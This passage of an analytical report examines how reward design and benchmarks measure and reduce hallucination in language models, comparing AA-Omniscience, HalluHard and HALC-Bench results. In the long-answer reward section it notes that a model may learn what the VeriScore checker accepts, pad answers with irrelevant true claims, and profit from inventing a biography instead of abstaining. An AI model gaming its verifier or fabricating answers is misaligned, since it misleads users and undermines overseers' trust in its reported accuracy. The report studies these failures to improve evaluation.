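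Rewarding the reasoning itself is one possible remedy. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) uses a language model to check each sentence of the reasoning against a source such as Wikipedia, and adds the average result to the reward for the final answer. The TruthRL team tried adding a reward for relevant, informative reasoning, but this left Llama's error rate on CRAG almost unchanged and slightly reduced accuracy. The extra reward may therefore need to target factual errors.

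### Rewards for long answers

Long answers can't simply be right, wrong or abstained. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three rewards:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that web searches support. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of the last two.

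They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then with GRPO, leaving out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table shows averages over six question sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
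| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail looks best when only claims are counted, but it produced the least popular answers because the model padded them with true but irrelevant statements. Rewarding both precision and relevance halved the number of unsupported claims and made the answers slightly more popular than the original model's. DPO had reached almost the same precision, but its answers were much less popular.

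Chen and colleagues used the same general method, VeriScore, to reward the answers and to test them, although different language models did the checking. They did not have people verify the results, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts.

Their reward also gives the model little reason to abstain. An answer with no claims scores 0 for precision and detail, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. When the model has no information about a person, an invented biography therefore scores at least as well on those two terms as "I don't know", and better if even one guess is right.

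## Hallucination rates of released models

Most trials of training methods used small open models. Independent tests suggest that the best commercial models now hallucinate much less than their predecessors did a year ago, but the measured rate depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for example, had a rate of about 1% on one test and more than 60% on another. Developers also change so many things between releases that these scores can't show how much of an improvement came from supervised fine-tuning or preference learning.

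### Short questions without search

AA-Omniscience is a large closed-book test that covers most current models. Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026 their company, Artificial Analysis, removed questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, which each model answers once, without search or other tools. The headline hallucination rate is still the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that aren't correct.

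The table shows four leading models on the new version, with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Figures marked "~" are calculated from the published ones, and the attempted column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of those not right | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Net score |
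|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | ~5% | ~7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ~65% | 50% | ~17% | ~21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | ~2% | ~4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ~69% | ~22% | ~24% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but out of 100 questions, Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong, while Fable gets 68 right and 22 wrong. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and Fable is better if it does less.

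Carbon came out a month after Argon. Its hallucination rate is almost three times as high, but for every 100 questions it gives 10 more right answers than Argon and only two or three more wrong ones.

The headline rate can rise even when a model makes no additional errors. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%.

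News reports sometimes give a much lower figure for Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes the 4.2% to AA-Omniscience and calls it the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of questions right. That description fits Argon, whose published rate is 4%, so Voss probably confused the two models. Voss also calls Carbon unreleased, although Google had made it generally available on November 10 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). Argon gets fewer than half of the questions right and mostly abstains on the rest, so its 4% rate doesn't mean that 96% of its responses are right.

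Scores have nevertheless risen a lot over the past year. In the first results from Artificial Analysis (2025), leading models scored slightly above 0, meaning that they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Carbon scored 54 on a harder set of questions. Memorized test questions don't seem to explain the scores, because the 86 models tested at the launch of the new version did about equally well on public and private questions.

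### A ranking that depends on the denominator

Two models that Artificial Analysis tested on the older version show how much the choice of denominator matters. Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*) and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in June 2026 (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*).

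| Model | Right | Wrong, of those not right | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | ~37% | ~39% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25% | 28% | ~21% | ~46% |

GLM-5.2 attempts only 47% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 attempts nearly all of them. GLM-5.2 therefore gives fewer wrong answers in total, but each answer it does give is more likely to be wrong. GPT-5.5's headline rate is about three times as high, but it does better in the last column, which shows how far a user can trust a given answer.

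### Long answers with citations

People often ask for explanations with sources rather than single facts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model generates the user's two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judging model then looks for the cited source and reads its text. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its designers chose answers that shouldn't change over time. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail, with up to five claims checked per response. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain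 an invented package, import or function call.

Under this strict standard, a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 54% doesn't mean that 54% of the claims are false. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 93%. That check covered only about 120 claims from 10 responses.

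The table shows average rates over the four subjects. A dash means that the paper has no result for that setting.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% | – |
| GLM-4.7 | – | 77.1% | – |
| Kimi K2 | – | 80.1% | – |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without it. Search mainly reduced invented references. On the research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of the model's claims still lacked support in the source, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. In programming, Opus 4.5's rate rose with search, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

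Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in every subject except programming, where follow-up questions tended to be narrower and so left less room for error.

GPT-5 does far worse on HalluHard than on LongFact, which covers well-documented topics. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without search. The tests differ in their topics and in whether a claim has to match a particular source, so neither result is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.

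OpenAI's models do much better than Z.ai's on HalluHard but worse by AA-Omniscience's headline rate. This is partly because HalluHard counts errors among the claims a model makes, so declining some questions doesn't directly lower the rate. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more when asked short questions than when asked for long answers, so a tendency to decline that helps on AA-Omniscience may have little effect when a model is asked for a detailed explanation.

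But the HalluHard paper tested GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2, which are older than the models in the AA-Omniscience comparison. This matters most for Z.ai, whose GLM-5 had a net score of −1 on AA-Omniscience, 35 points above its predecessor, according to *z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026). GLM-4.7 may therefore have done badly on both tests, and its HalluHard result is weak evidence of how often GLM-5.2 would fail.

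### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also used 350 short questions to test when models abstain. Some asked about artworks and research papers that don't exist, and others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to make up answers about the obscure ones. The researchers explain that an obscure painting has left some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented one has left none.

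A model can do well on tests that ask only about nonexistent things, such as the imaginary animals used to test R-Tuning, and still make up answers about a real person or paper that it has little information about.

GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with reasoning, particularly on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's model did so less often. Shi and colleagues found that reasoning training makes models less willing to decline, but this effect may therefore depend on how the developer carries out the training.

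### Inventing evidence from a document

The reversal is clearer when the answer should come from a supplied document. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) fills a model's input with long documents and asks for a figure that the relevant document doesn't contain. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model doesn't invent the figure. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and GLM-5.1 87.2%.

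On AA-Omniscience, GLM-5.1's hallucination rate was 29% and GPT-5.5's was 86%. So GPT-5.5 gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining far more often when it has to rely on recall, but it invents evidence less often when it can check a document. Both results are for the same two models, so a difference between versions can't explain the reversal. Declining to answer is also the right response to every question that tests for invented evidence, whereas on AA-Omniscience each abstention gives up a chance of being right.

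An earlier University of Hong Kong comparison of 37 models found a similar gap between the two kinds of error. The models generally followed their instructions and source material well but still made up facts.

On some tests the newest models have little advantage. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks what models write against a reference world whose state is known. On its hardest grid tasks, with reasoning on, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 17.8%, while OpenAI's older o3 had 15.5%. These tasks were selected because several models did badly on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on the whole test.

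### What caused the improvement

GLM-5 is an example of why a lower rate is hard to attribute to a training method. Its 35-point gain came with a new reinforcement learning technique called slime, but *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai also more than doubled the model's size. A larger model can store more facts, which raises the net score even if the model is no better at abstaining.

Comparing models of the same size removes only one of these differences. GLM-5.2 is the same size as GLM-5.1 and did much better on tests of science and programming, but its hallucination rate fell only from 29.4% to 28.1%. It also wrote about 65% more text per task, most of it reasoning. The small improvement could come from longer reasoning, additional training or different data.

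In HalluHard, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions was 46.4% with reasoning turned off and 25.7% at the highest setting. The rate did not fall steadily with more reasoning, since it was 28.8% at the low setting and 33.5% at the medium one. A developer could report a large fall in hallucination by changing the default reasoning setting or turning on search, without changing the model's parameters.

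Comparing changes in right answers and abstentions can narrow down why a model's score improved. GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, and Artificial Analysis attributes most of the gain to greater knowledge, with only a modest fall in the hallucination rate. Better pretraining data or a larger model could produce that pattern.

By contrast, Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 55%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%. The newer model was evidently better at withholding wrong answers, with no noticeable gain in knowledge.

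Training that rewards abstention can have this effect, as it did for Llama in the TruthRL experiments. But supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples, or a check at inference that withholds inconsistent answers, could also make a model abstain more. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, so crediting the fall to preference learning would require information about how Google trained both models.

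Developers' own announcements can be even harder to interpret. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), reports that Neon, a Gemini model released in November, had the lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests of Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The article gives no rate, denominator or training method. The claim matters to users of the Gemini app because *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neon has replaced Argon there, so Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience no longer applies to the model they use.

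Developers do now have more reason to train for abstention than they had when most prominent tests rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis ranks models by an overall index in which AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If $a$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $w$ is the share it gets wrong, the test contributes

$$10a + 5\left(1 - \frac{w}{1-a}\right)$$

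points to the index. For a model with Carbon's scores, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises this total on average only if the answer is more than about 58% likely to be right. This gives developers an incentive, but it isn't evidence about which training methods they used in response.

A better test of post-training would use open models whose developers release a copy after each stage, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues did to measure sycophancy. Running AA-Omniscience on OLMo 3 before and after preference learning would keep the model's size and pretraining data fixed. The tester would also have to use the same prompt, allow the same amount of reasoning and turn search off. Including the base model would be harder, because it may not follow an instruction to say "I don't know". The prompt could include solved examples with some abstentions, though the number of abstentions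 might affect how often the model abstains.
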